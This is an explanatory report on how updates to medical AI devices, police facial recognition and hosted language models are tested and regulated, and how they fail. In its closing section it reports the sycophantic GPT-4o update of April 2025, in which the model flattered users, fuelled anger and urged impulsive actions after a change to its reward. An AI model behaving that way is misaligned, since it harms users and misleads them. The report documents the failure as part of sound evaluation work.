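Passing does not show that the versions perform equally well. An update that is truly two points worse will pass the 400-episode test about 60% of the time. Passing it is correct under the rule, which tolerates a loss of up to five points.

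### Bio-creep

Suppose the manufacturer releases ten such updates, each with fewer false alarms and sensitivity two percentage points lower than the one before. If it compares each update only with its predecessor, sensitivity can fall from 90% to 70% without any update breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one approved.

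Comparing each update with the original device stops this decline early. The third update is six points below the original and would pass less than one time in 20.

The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each update with both the original and the latest version. This catches a steady decline from the original but can miss a decline that follows an improvement. If the original catches 80% of episodes and the first update catches 90%, seven more updates that each lose two points bring sensitivity down to 76%. None of the updates is more than five points below its predecessor or the original, yet sensitivity has fallen 14 points from its peak. With a five-point limit, comparing each update with every approved version would stop the decline at 86%, because the next update, at 84%, would be six points below the best. In an appendix to the guidance, the FDA asks how manufacturers will compare an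 update with "previously validated versions, including the original", which could mean all of them, but the main text mentions only the original and the latest.

Under the FDA's most common route, called 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, section 515C requires a comparison with the version the FDA reviewed before those changes, so a competitor can't use a degraded update as its standard. Once the FDA has cleared a later application that includes the changes, however, the updated version can serve as the standard, so the standard can still change over the years.

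### Twenty useless updates

Chance causes a different problem. Suppose a manufacturer proposes 20 updates that don't improve the device at all, and tests each for an improvement on new cases at the 5% level. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

A manufacturer that proposes an update every month will propose 20 in less than two years. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests at 0.25% each, the chance of approving at least one useless update is just under 5%. But each test then needs slightly more than twice as many cases to keep 80% power, and the manufacturer must know in advance how many updates it will propose.

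Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, looked for rules that deal with both chance and bio-creep. They observed that the FDA's 2019 paper gave no specific designs for such rules. They also worried about commercial motives, because companies have sometimes changed medical products to extend a patent, sell a supposedly improved version, or give competitors a moving target.

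Their rules need a definition of an acceptable update. A device usually has several measures of performance, such as sensitivity and specificity. If *m* is the score on measure *k*, *f* the old model, *f′* the new one and ε the margin, the update is acceptable when

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \ \text{for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{for at least one } k$$

ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% when the FDA reviewed it. With margins of five points, an update that scored 83% and 92% would be acceptable, but one that scored 80% and 95% would not.

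### Policies with an error budget

Feng and colleagues compared four ways of deciding whether to approve an update. Two simple policies test each update at the 5% level against either the original model or the latest approved one. The other two limit errors over a whole series of updates.

The stricter of these, BAC, limits the expected number of bad approvals. An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model. The researchers allowed an average of 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds of updates. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the 15-round window. If the manufacturer proposes one update per round, each is tested at a significance level of a little over 1%. With an unlimited window, the allowance would eventually run out, and the manufacturer could never approve another update.

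Under BAC, an update must beat the approved models one by one, from oldest to newest, and fails at the first one it can't beat. The multiple comparisons need no further correction, because a bad update can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first model against which it is truly unacceptable, and the test limits the chance of that. The policy also lets the manufacturer check the results several times as data come in, and divides the permitted error among these checks.

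BABR, the other policy, is more generous to manufacturers that make real progress. It limits the ratio of bad approvals to "benchmarks", which are approved models that have proved better than the previous benchmark. Each new benchmark earns more budget. Ordinary approvals earn no extra budget, because a manufacturer could increase their number by switching back and forth between two models that are each an acceptable replacement for the other.

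The researchers ran each simulation 50 times with margins of five points. The table gives the approved model's sensitivity, in per cent, at the end of the run for the first two scenarios and averaged over the run for the last two.

| Policy | Updates steadily worse (end) | Updates improve, then fall and rise (end) | Retraining on more and more data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
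| Keep the first model | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Test against the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Test against the latest | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

In the first scenario, each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two, so every two updates left the device 1.25 points worse on both. Testing against the latest model let this happen repeatedly, and sensitivity ended about seven points below the first model's. In the second scenario, testing against the original model was the weaker policy because it allowed the device to lose much of what it had gained.

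BAC and BABR avoided both failures, but when the updates were mostly good, as in the last two columns, approving everything gave the best average. With growing data it was nearly ten points ahead of BAC, because patients did not have to wait for proof. Of the policies that control errors, BABR lost the least when improvements were large. Feng and colleagues write that BABR's final model was about four points behind the one approved by testing against the latest, but their table shows equally good final models and a gap of only 1.4 points in the average.

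The value of a strict policy therefore depends on how often manufacturers propose bad updates, which simulations can't show. The simulated manufacturers also had plenty of data, collecting 200 new labelled cases per round in the second scenario and 650 in the last. The manufacturer of a device for a rare condition might take years to collect that many.

### When the patients change

These comparisons assume that the patients stay much the same. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when patients change, using models whose performance rose and fell over time. Each proposed model was worse than the current one on average. When the two models rose and fell together, BAC still controlled its errors. When one rose as the other fell, the proposed model sometimes looked better and BAC approved it. Sensitivity then averaged 68.7% over the run, compared with 71.2% for a manufacturer that never updated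 its model. By the end, it was 63.3%, compared with 77.3%.

The policy is thus least reliable under drift, which is a common reason for updating a model. The researchers advise checking that the models' ranking is fairly stable before using BAC or BABR. They also suggest that human experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

### One test set, many versions

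The calculations above also assume new test data for each update. Labels are expensive, so a manufacturer will be tempted to reuse the same test set.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that are all truly 90% accurate and tests them on the same 500 cases. By chance, the best of them will score about 92.5% if their errors are unrelated. The developer releases that version and reports a gain of 2.5 points, which disappears with new patients. In practice the overestimate is smaller because versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and with 5,000 cases it would be at most about 0.8 points. But it can grow if the developer uses each result to design the next version, because the test set then in effect becomes training data.

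The FDA asks manufacturers to keep the test data away from the model's developers, and to explain how they will prevent developers from learning too much about a test set that is reused. It does not prescribe a method or limit the number of uses.

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by testing each update only on cases collected after the manufacturer proposes it. This is the safest design, but it delays the update and needs new labels every time. They also mention methods from machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many models to be scored on the same hidden data. With the Ladder, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, the organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear amount. With the "reusable holdout", by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, the organiser adds random noise to some answers so that entrants learn less about the hidden cases. Neither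 method can help if an update uses a measurement missing from the stored cases, such as a new blood marker.

### Changes nobody planned

One objection to the scheme is that a manufacturer can't foresee which changes it will need. A plan written in 2018 would not have mentioned Covid-19, which within weeks changed the patients arriving at emergency departments. The FDA partly agrees, since it believes that most changes to a device's indications would be hard to assess in advance. Retraining can also have unexpected results, as in an FDA example where retrained intensive-care software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan contains no test for it.

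A plan can specify the procedure for an update without specifying what will cause it. A manufacturer can state in advance that it will retrain when it observes drift, how it will collect the data, and what the new model must achieve. The plan then covers drift caused by a pandemic that nobody predicted, as long as the device keeps its intended use and the manufacturer can still follow the protocol. Manufacturers can also predict some changes that surprise hospitals. The Aberdeen upgrade, for example, involved a new version of the scanner software, and the FDA lists new versions of an image source among the changes that may suit a plan.

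The objection does not show that plans do harm, because any change outside the plan goes through ordinary review, as it would have without one, and the manufacturer can apply to amend the plan. But plans help least in an emergency, when a manufacturer most needs to act fast and the protocol itself may no longer fit. Broader plans would help, and companies have good reason to ask for them, but the FDA would know less about what it was authorising.

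### What is left for the operator

US device law makes the manufacturer responsible for testing updates. The plans do not require hospitals to test, and the guidance is addressed to companies. Hospitals mainly get information. The FDA recommends that the label state that the device has a plan and warn that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. It also recommends that the label describe the changes made so far, the data behind them and the current performance. The EU AI Act's rules on substantial modification also allow for changes planned in advance.

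The FDA raises other protections only as questions for manufacturers to consider, such as whether users can read the new label before an update, whether they can refuse the update, whether they can see the version number beside each result, and whether the manufacturer will return to the previous version if something goes wrong. Manufacturers should also describe their plans for monitoring after release. The FDA asks how they would detect a decline in performance in one group of patients, but it doesn't specify a statistic or schedule.

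The manufacturer's tests can't establish how well an update works at a particular hospital, so hospitals have reason to validate a vendor's model on their own patients, as the sepsis studies did. The operator of intensive-care software could count alarms per patient per day before and after each update, which requires no labelled data. If the vendor allows it, the hospital could also run both versions on stored episodes and have a doctor review the cases where their outputs differ.

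A hospital can't do this if updates install automatically overnight without notice. Before buying, it can ask for the authorised plan, or at least the public summary, and write into the contract a right to advance notice of updates and a right to delay them. The hospital's own test is more important when the algorithm is adapted locally, because other hospitals may not be running the same version.

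## Police facial recognition in the United Kingdom

US device law leaves the testing of updates to the manufacturer, but the Court of Appeal of England and Wales has ruled that a police force can't leave checks for bias to the supplier of its facial recognition software.

Police mainly use facial recognition in two ways. In live recognition, cameras scan passers-by, and the software compares each face with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. In retrospective recognition, an officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, and the software searches stored photographs for similar faces. Every force can search the Police National Database this way. In both cases, the algorithm gives each pair of faces a similarity score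 and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

### The Bridges judgment

In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered a trial of live facial recognition by South Wales Police. Edward Bridges complained that the force had used the technology on him on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. The force had licensed the software, NeoFace Watch, from the technology company NEC.

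One of Bridges's arguments concerned the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. He argued that facial recognition can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often, and that the force had never properly looked into this.

Paul Roberts, a manager in the NEC group, gave evidence that the company releases a new version of the algorithm about once a year, each with additional training. He said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the data's exact makeup was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, replied that without those details the force could not tell whether the software was biased.

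The force also relied on a review by one of its constables, Dominic Edgell, of 290 alerts from its deployments. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 were false, as were 84 of the 102 for women. About 98% of the people in both the true and the false alerts were white. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

But to measure bias, he needed to know what share of the women and men who walked past were wrongly flagged, and so how many of each there were. The software wrongly flagged women at a lower rate than men if half the crowd were women, but at a higher rate if women made up less than about 40% of it. Nobody could know which was true, because the force deleted the data on people who caused no alert. This protected privacy, but it also meant that ordinary use of the system could not reveal a bias.

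The court held that the force had "never sought to satisfy themselves", directly or through independent verification, that NeoFace Watch was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not allow the force to discharge its duty, which the force could not delegate. Having officers check every match before acting was not enough either, because people also misidentify faces. The court added that the duty applies to trials of the technology, and that acquiring information about possible bias may matter even more before or during a trial.

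The court did not find that NeoFace Watch was biased. Bridges had not claimed that it was, and the judges declined to choose between Roberts's and Jain's evidence. They required only reasonable steps and did not prescribe a test or sample size. Bridges also won because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras, which made the force's data protection assessment deficient. He lost on two other grounds, including proportionality. The only remedy was a declaration, so the judgment did not ban live recognition.

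The judges described the equality duty as a continuing one, though they did not rule on algorithm updates specifically. NEC replaces its algorithm about once a year, so a force that has checked one version would probably have to make new enquiries about the next.

### Testing live recognition in the laboratory

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) can calculate the rates that Edgell could not, using a method and dataset designed to reveal differences by ethnicity, age and sex. It tested NEC's algorithm for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in 2023. It then used the same method and data to test Corsight AI's Apollo 4, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, published the results in March 2026.

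Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Corsight's software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist. It wrongly matched 1 in 5,700 people who were not on the watchlist when the list had 18,000 images, and 1 in 57,000 when it had 1,800.

The false-match rate depends on the length of the watchlist because the software compares each passer-by with every image. If *f* is the chance that one comparison of two different people produces a match, the chance of a false match against *N* images is

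$$1-(1-f)^N \approx Nf$$

Both of NPL's results give an *f* of about 1 in 100 million. A force that lengthens its watchlist from 1,800 to 18,000 images will therefore get ten times as many false alerts from the same model at the same threshold. The number of false alerts also depends on which faces are on the watchlist. In South Wales, several of the false alerts for women involved the same two people on the watchlist, whose features were so generic that they matched many passers-by.

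NPL found no statistically significant differences by sex or ethnicity. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 94% of Black men on the watchlist and 86% of white men, the highest and lowest rates for any group. In a comparison of only these two groups, an eight-point gap would have been significant with about 110 people in each, so the groups were probably smaller or NPL corrected for multiple comparisons.

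### The rule of three

False matches are so rare in live recognition that a test of one group may find none. That does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false match in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with such a result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

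Under the statistical rule of three, a tester needs about 18,000 trials in a group with no false match to show with 95% confidence that the group's false-match rate is below 1 in 6,000. Testing three ethnic groups, each split by sex, would require 108,000 trials. A single false match in a group raises its requirement to about 28,500. The trials must also involve different people, since 18,000 pictures of 300 people would provide much less information about the rest of the population.

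A test with fewer trials can miss a serious difference. If a tester uses 1,000 people from each group and one group's true false-match rate is ten times Corsight's average of 1 in 5,700, the test will still find no false matches in that group about one time in six. A finding of "no significant difference" from a test that small is weak evidence of equal treatment.

### Tests on the street

Essex Police had claimed in an impact assessment that its system produced one false alert in more than 383,000 attempted matches, and said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to treat different groups equally. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the 0.6 came from NPL's test of NEC's algorithm. Each developer calculates scores differently, so a threshold that suits one algorithm may not suit another. An operator that changes supplier therefore has to set the threshold again.

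The force paused live facial recognition after it identified possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the data protection regulator. The force's last listed deployment was on 26 August 2025.

Between January and June 2025, University of Cambridge researchers studied the system in use. One experiment used paid actors on the watchlist to measure how often the cameras recognised them. At the operational threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of them, far below the 89% in the laboratory. False matches were very rare.

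Poor light, distance, awkward angles and crowds could explain such a gap. They tend to lower the scores, which has the same effect as raising the threshold, so the system misses more people and makes fewer false matches. At NPL's rate for a watchlist of 1,800 images, 383,000 passers-by would produce about seven false alerts, but Essex reported one. The lower number fits this explanation, though a shorter watchlist could also account for it.

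A street test with about 194 passes by actors is enough to detect a fall in the recognition rate from 50% to 40%, assuming that the passes are independent and the baseline is known. A force could repeat the test after an update or a change of camera. But a test with actors is far too small to measure false matches in each ethnic group, which takes tens of thousands of trials. Deployment records are large enough, but they don't include the ethnicity of the people scanned or the wanted people whom the system missed.

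A laboratory can test large numbers of images and run the same ones through each new version, so any difference in the results must come from the software. But the Essex results suggest that laboratory images may make the system seem more accurate than it is in use. A police force therefore needs both laboratory and field tests, and it should not present the laboratory's 89% as the share of wanted people its cameras will find.

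### The national database search

NPL found much larger bias in the national database search. The Home Office, the interior ministry, runs the database with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policy across forces. According to its *Summary* (2025) of the test results, the Home Office upgraded the face search in 2021 and, with police bodies, commissioned an independent test in winter 2023. Forces make about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs.

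The algorithm was version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, released in 2020. By the time the results became public, in December 2025, Cognitec had reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Unlike the clinic whose vendor replaced its model overnight, the police had a model that stayed the same while better ones became available. They had been using it for about two years before they commissioned the test.

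At the setting police used, the search returned the right person more than 99% of the time when that person's photograph was in the database. The table shows how often NPL's searches produced a false match at a lower threshold. The figures come from Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* and, for Black men, from a press report in the AI Incident Database.

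| Group | Searches with a false match | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Asian | 4% | 1 in 25 |
| Black | 5.5% | 1 in 18 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1 in 10 |

The false match rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men, so a test that reported results only by ethnicity would not have shown where most of the errors were. A tester doesn't need an enormous sample to detect differences this large. With 300 searches per group, a tester would expect 12 false matches for Asian people and probably none for white people.

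### Changing the threshold

A force can reduce false matches without changing the model by raising the threshold, as the Aberdeen screening service did to reduce recalls. In an invented example, the highest score that an innocent person gets in a search averages 43 in group A and 51 in group B, with a standard deviation of 5. The right person's photograph scores 75 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The results below assume that the scores follow normal distributions.

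| Threshold | Right person found | False match, group A | False match, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99.4% | 0.03% | 3.6% |
| 65 | 95.2% | 0.0005% | 0.26% |
| 70 | 79.8% | almost never | 0.007% |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 reduces the false matches in group B from about 360 in 10,000 searches to fewer than one, but the search then misses one in five of the people it should find. The model still gives innocent people in group B higher scores than those in group A, and the relative gap in false matches widens, from about 100 times group A's rate to more than 2,000 times. Fewer innocent people come under suspicion, which matters most to them, but a test of 10,000 searches per group would probably find no significant difference between the groups at 70. The difference will return if someone later lowers the threshold.

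Police leaders learned of the National Physical Laboratory's findings of bias in September 2024, according to DESIblitz, and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The NPCC lowered the threshold again after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. NPCC documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%, according to an investigation by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates quoted in Briefly's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In that account, the reversal came a month after the order. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the investigators which threshold was in use. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) reports that police inspectors later found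 that the NPCC told chief constables of the increase in November 2024 and reversed it the same month.

The forces' complaint had some merit. The higher threshold would have removed potential matches from about 10,500 of the 25,000 searches made each month. If NPL's false-match rates held in real use, false matches could explain only a minority of these, so the police probably lost many genuine leads. But the number of leads is not a measure of how many were correct, and the police had no good record of how many led to a conviction or a wrongful arrest. They could have kept the higher threshold for most searches and allowed a lower one for serious crimes, with stricter checks. The NPCC instead lowered it for all searches, and the public did not learn of the bias for another year.

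In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said the regulator had first heard of the bias the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Although NPL was independent of both the vendor and the forces, the people who decided how to respond to its results had ties to the forces that wanted more leads.

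### Retesting and human checks

The College of Policing, which sets standards for the police, published its monitoring guidance in June 2025, after these events. It advises forces to test AI tools periodically after adoption for new biases, and to set alarm limits that trigger human review and retesting. The guidance calls these limits thresholds, but they are not match thresholds. It says forces should retest at regular intervals even if no limit has been breached, and more often and more thoroughly for riskier tools. They should also watch for suppliers' upgrades, appoint someone to monitor for drift, and plan for how switching a tool off would affect other systems. Chief constables remain accountable for the tools they buy.

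The guidance gives no figures for the limits or intervals. In its trial, South Wales Police had a limit of 1 false alert in 1,000. At NPL's rate for Corsight's algorithm, a watchlist would need more than 100,000 images to reach that limit, so only a drastic failure would breach it. The limit also applied to the crowd as a whole, so one group's rate could be many times higher without breaching it.

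The Home Office relies on two people to catch false matches in the national search. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer must look for other evidence. In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services found that investigators did not always look for other evidence. A match does not meet the legal requirement for identification evidence, but about a third of database users in a Home Office survey thought it did or were unsure. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

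New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. His case shows that a false match can get past the human checks, but not that the algorithm's bias was to blame.

Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records, which could reveal how often this happens. NPCC figures in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* show that only 12 of the 43 forces had audited enough, and ten of those had audited more than required. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 had submitted incomplete figures or none.

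### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

The Home Office chose a new algorithm, MBSS, from the company Idemia, in a competition that included tests of the bidders' software. NPL then tested MBSS and found settings at which it was highly accurate, with no significant variation between groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026. In November 2026 it said police would be able to use the algorithm in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The inspectors want the new national system in place by December 2027. Big Brother Watch objects that, until then, forces will go on using an algorithm they know to be biased.

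The Home Office says it will base the new algorithm's settings partly on NPL's evidence and monitor the service in use. But it also says the police can consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". They could therefore repeat what they did in 2024, when they had good evidence for one threshold and chose another.

On 4 November 2026, the Home Office announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition, with a new code of practice and an independent body that can pause deployments. Forces would have to show evidence from independent testing that the technology does not discriminate by age, sex or race, a more definite requirement than the reasonable steps required by Bridges. The government intends to include the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet laid before Parliament in mid-November. William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance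 camera commissioner, asked who will judge whether a particular use works and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*.

The government is also setting up a centre called Police.AI to build and test AI models for policing. It will keep a registry of the AI tools that forces use and the steps they took to ensure each tool was reliable before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026). Such a registry would not have recorded the reversal of November 2024, when only the threshold changed and the algorithm stayed the same. To catch a change like that, the law would have to require new evidence whenever police change the threshold or the version, and require them to publish the setting they use.

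## Language models that change under an unchanged name

The British police knew which version of the face-search algorithm they were running, but an organisation that rents a language model may know only the model's name. The developer can change almost everything about the model without changing that name.

### What happens to a request

Suppose the clinic builds its own triage tool on a hosted language model, which runs on the developer's computers. The clinic's software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. For each patient, it sends the intake form, an instruction to answer "urgent" or "routine", and the name of the model to use. A filter may then screen the text, a router picks the servers that will handle it, and the service may add a system prompt. The model calculates a probability for each possible next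 token (a word or part of a word), picks one and repeats this until the answer is complete. Another filter may check the answer before the clinic receives it.

Each of these steps can change. Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes into layers. At the model layer, a developer can alter the weights (the learned parameters) or the numerical precision at which its servers store them. Lower precision saves memory but can affect the answers. The system layer includes prompts, filters, routing, the tools a model can use and the amount of computation it may use. At the surface layer, a company's chatbot can behave differently from its API under the same model name.

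Two companies can also serve different systems under the same model name. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI and Groq both serve gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, but Together AI publishes the precision it uses and Groq does not. A clinic that switches hosts should therefore treat the switch as an update.

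Routing can replace the model altogether. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* explains that requests may fall back to GPT-5.2 if automated systems judge them to be risky cybersecurity work. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a user of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex described how it became much slower one afternoon and felt different. The user switched on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 in the field that names the model. The report is unverified, but any operator can run the same check by storing the model name returned with each answer and raising an alarm when it changes.

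### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is a name for one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the developer can redirect to a newer version. In an older list of its models, OpenAI said that the alias "gpt-4o" pointed to the latest version of GPT-4o and that each response included the name of the exact version used. Another alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", pointed to whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using.

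Aliases keep customers' software running when the developer retires an old version. But the version that the clinic approved can disappear without any action by the clinic. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the Chinese developer moved the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten releases between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025. The gaps between releases averaged about nine weeks, and the shortest was seven days. A clinic that needs 16 weeks to label 316 cases could have finished its test in only one of the nine gaps. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias at another model, V4 Flash, and announced that the alias would stop working on 24 July.

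DeepSeek published a dated log entry for each release, so a customer who read the log could have scheduled a test. The entries mostly report gains on benchmarks, such as a rise from 74.8% to 82.8% on a set of mathematics problems in December 2024. A clinic can't tell from these entries whether the new version is better at triage.

The model behind a name can change even if the name includes a version number. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the model behind "deepseek-v4-flash" with a version whose last stage of training had been redone. On 10 September it retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 without changing its name. However, Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots since its Claude 4.6 generation. Operators have to read the documentation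 to know whether a name refers to a fixed snapshot.

OpenAI has advised developers to pin their software to a model snapshot and to build their own tests. It warned that the same prompt could work differently on another snapshot, and didn't count these differences as breaking changes. Pinning is only temporary, because OpenAI retires older models. Its *Deprecations* records a notice of 20 July 2026 that some older audio and transcription models would be removed from the API on 20 January 2027. Six months should be enough to test a replacement if the operator starts at once. Pinning also may not prevent changes to the filters and routing around the model.

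### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In 2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June snapshots. In the first version of the paper, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. It answered correctly for 97.6% in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

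All 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a model which answers "prime" to everything would score 100%. They tested the snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". They argued that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the original test did not show it had lost an ability. A model acquires most of its abilities in its long initial training. Fine-tuning, which developers repeat often, affects which of those abilities it displays.

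Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on the full set was 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. If its results on the primes were the same as in the earlier test, subtracting them from the totals gives its results on the composites.

| GPT-4 on | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

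After the same update, accuracy appeared to fall sharply on the primes and improve greatly on the composites. On the balanced set, it fell to about chance.

The two groups' results for the March version seem to conflict, but the groups tested it on different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, and the March version could recognise those. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and removed any with a factor below 30, so none could be recognised by its last digit. Apart from checking the last digit, the March version may therefore have had little ability that a later version could lose.

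Chen and colleagues would probably disagree. They read the March version's working for eight numbers, found the logic mostly sound, and counted seven correct conclusions. In its answer for 19997, the model lists the primes up to 139, states that none divides the number, and concludes that it is prime. Chen and colleagues regard this as correct reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as pretence because the model never does the divisions.

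An operator does not need to settle that dispute, because a change in behaviour is enough to break a product, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. In another of the study's tests, the June version added text around the code it wrote, so the code no longer ran as delivered. A firm that fed the output straight into another program would have had a fault even if the code itself was correct.

The update also had mixed effects. GPT-4 improved on questions that need several steps of research, and GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime test. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 declined partly because it no longer followed the instruction to reason step by step. Its average answer on the prime test shrank from 638 characters to 4, which an operator could have noticed on the first day without labelling any answers.

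### What the developers' own tests missed

OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it gave pleasing answers even where these harmed users. It validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

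OpenAI's standard test sets gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the A/B test. A larger A/B test would only have made the misleading result more certain, because users tend to approve of flattery.

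Over the following weekend OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that the update had gone wrong. The company changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, ChatGPT's users had the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again, all under one name. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. An operator using a pinned snapshot in the API should have been unaffected, but one using "chatgpt-4o-latest" presumably received the sycophantic version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback.

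Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, although Anthropic had not meant to change the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run them. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A wrong setting on other servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

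The remaining fault began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Some servers calculated token probabilities at 16-bit precision but ran other operations at 32-bit, so two parts of the system could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the choices. Engineers had worked around one symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a different fault in the shortcut that finds the most probable tokens, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

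Users noticed the faults first, in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation and began to investigate only late in the month. The company gives several reasons why its tests missed them. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely moved. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

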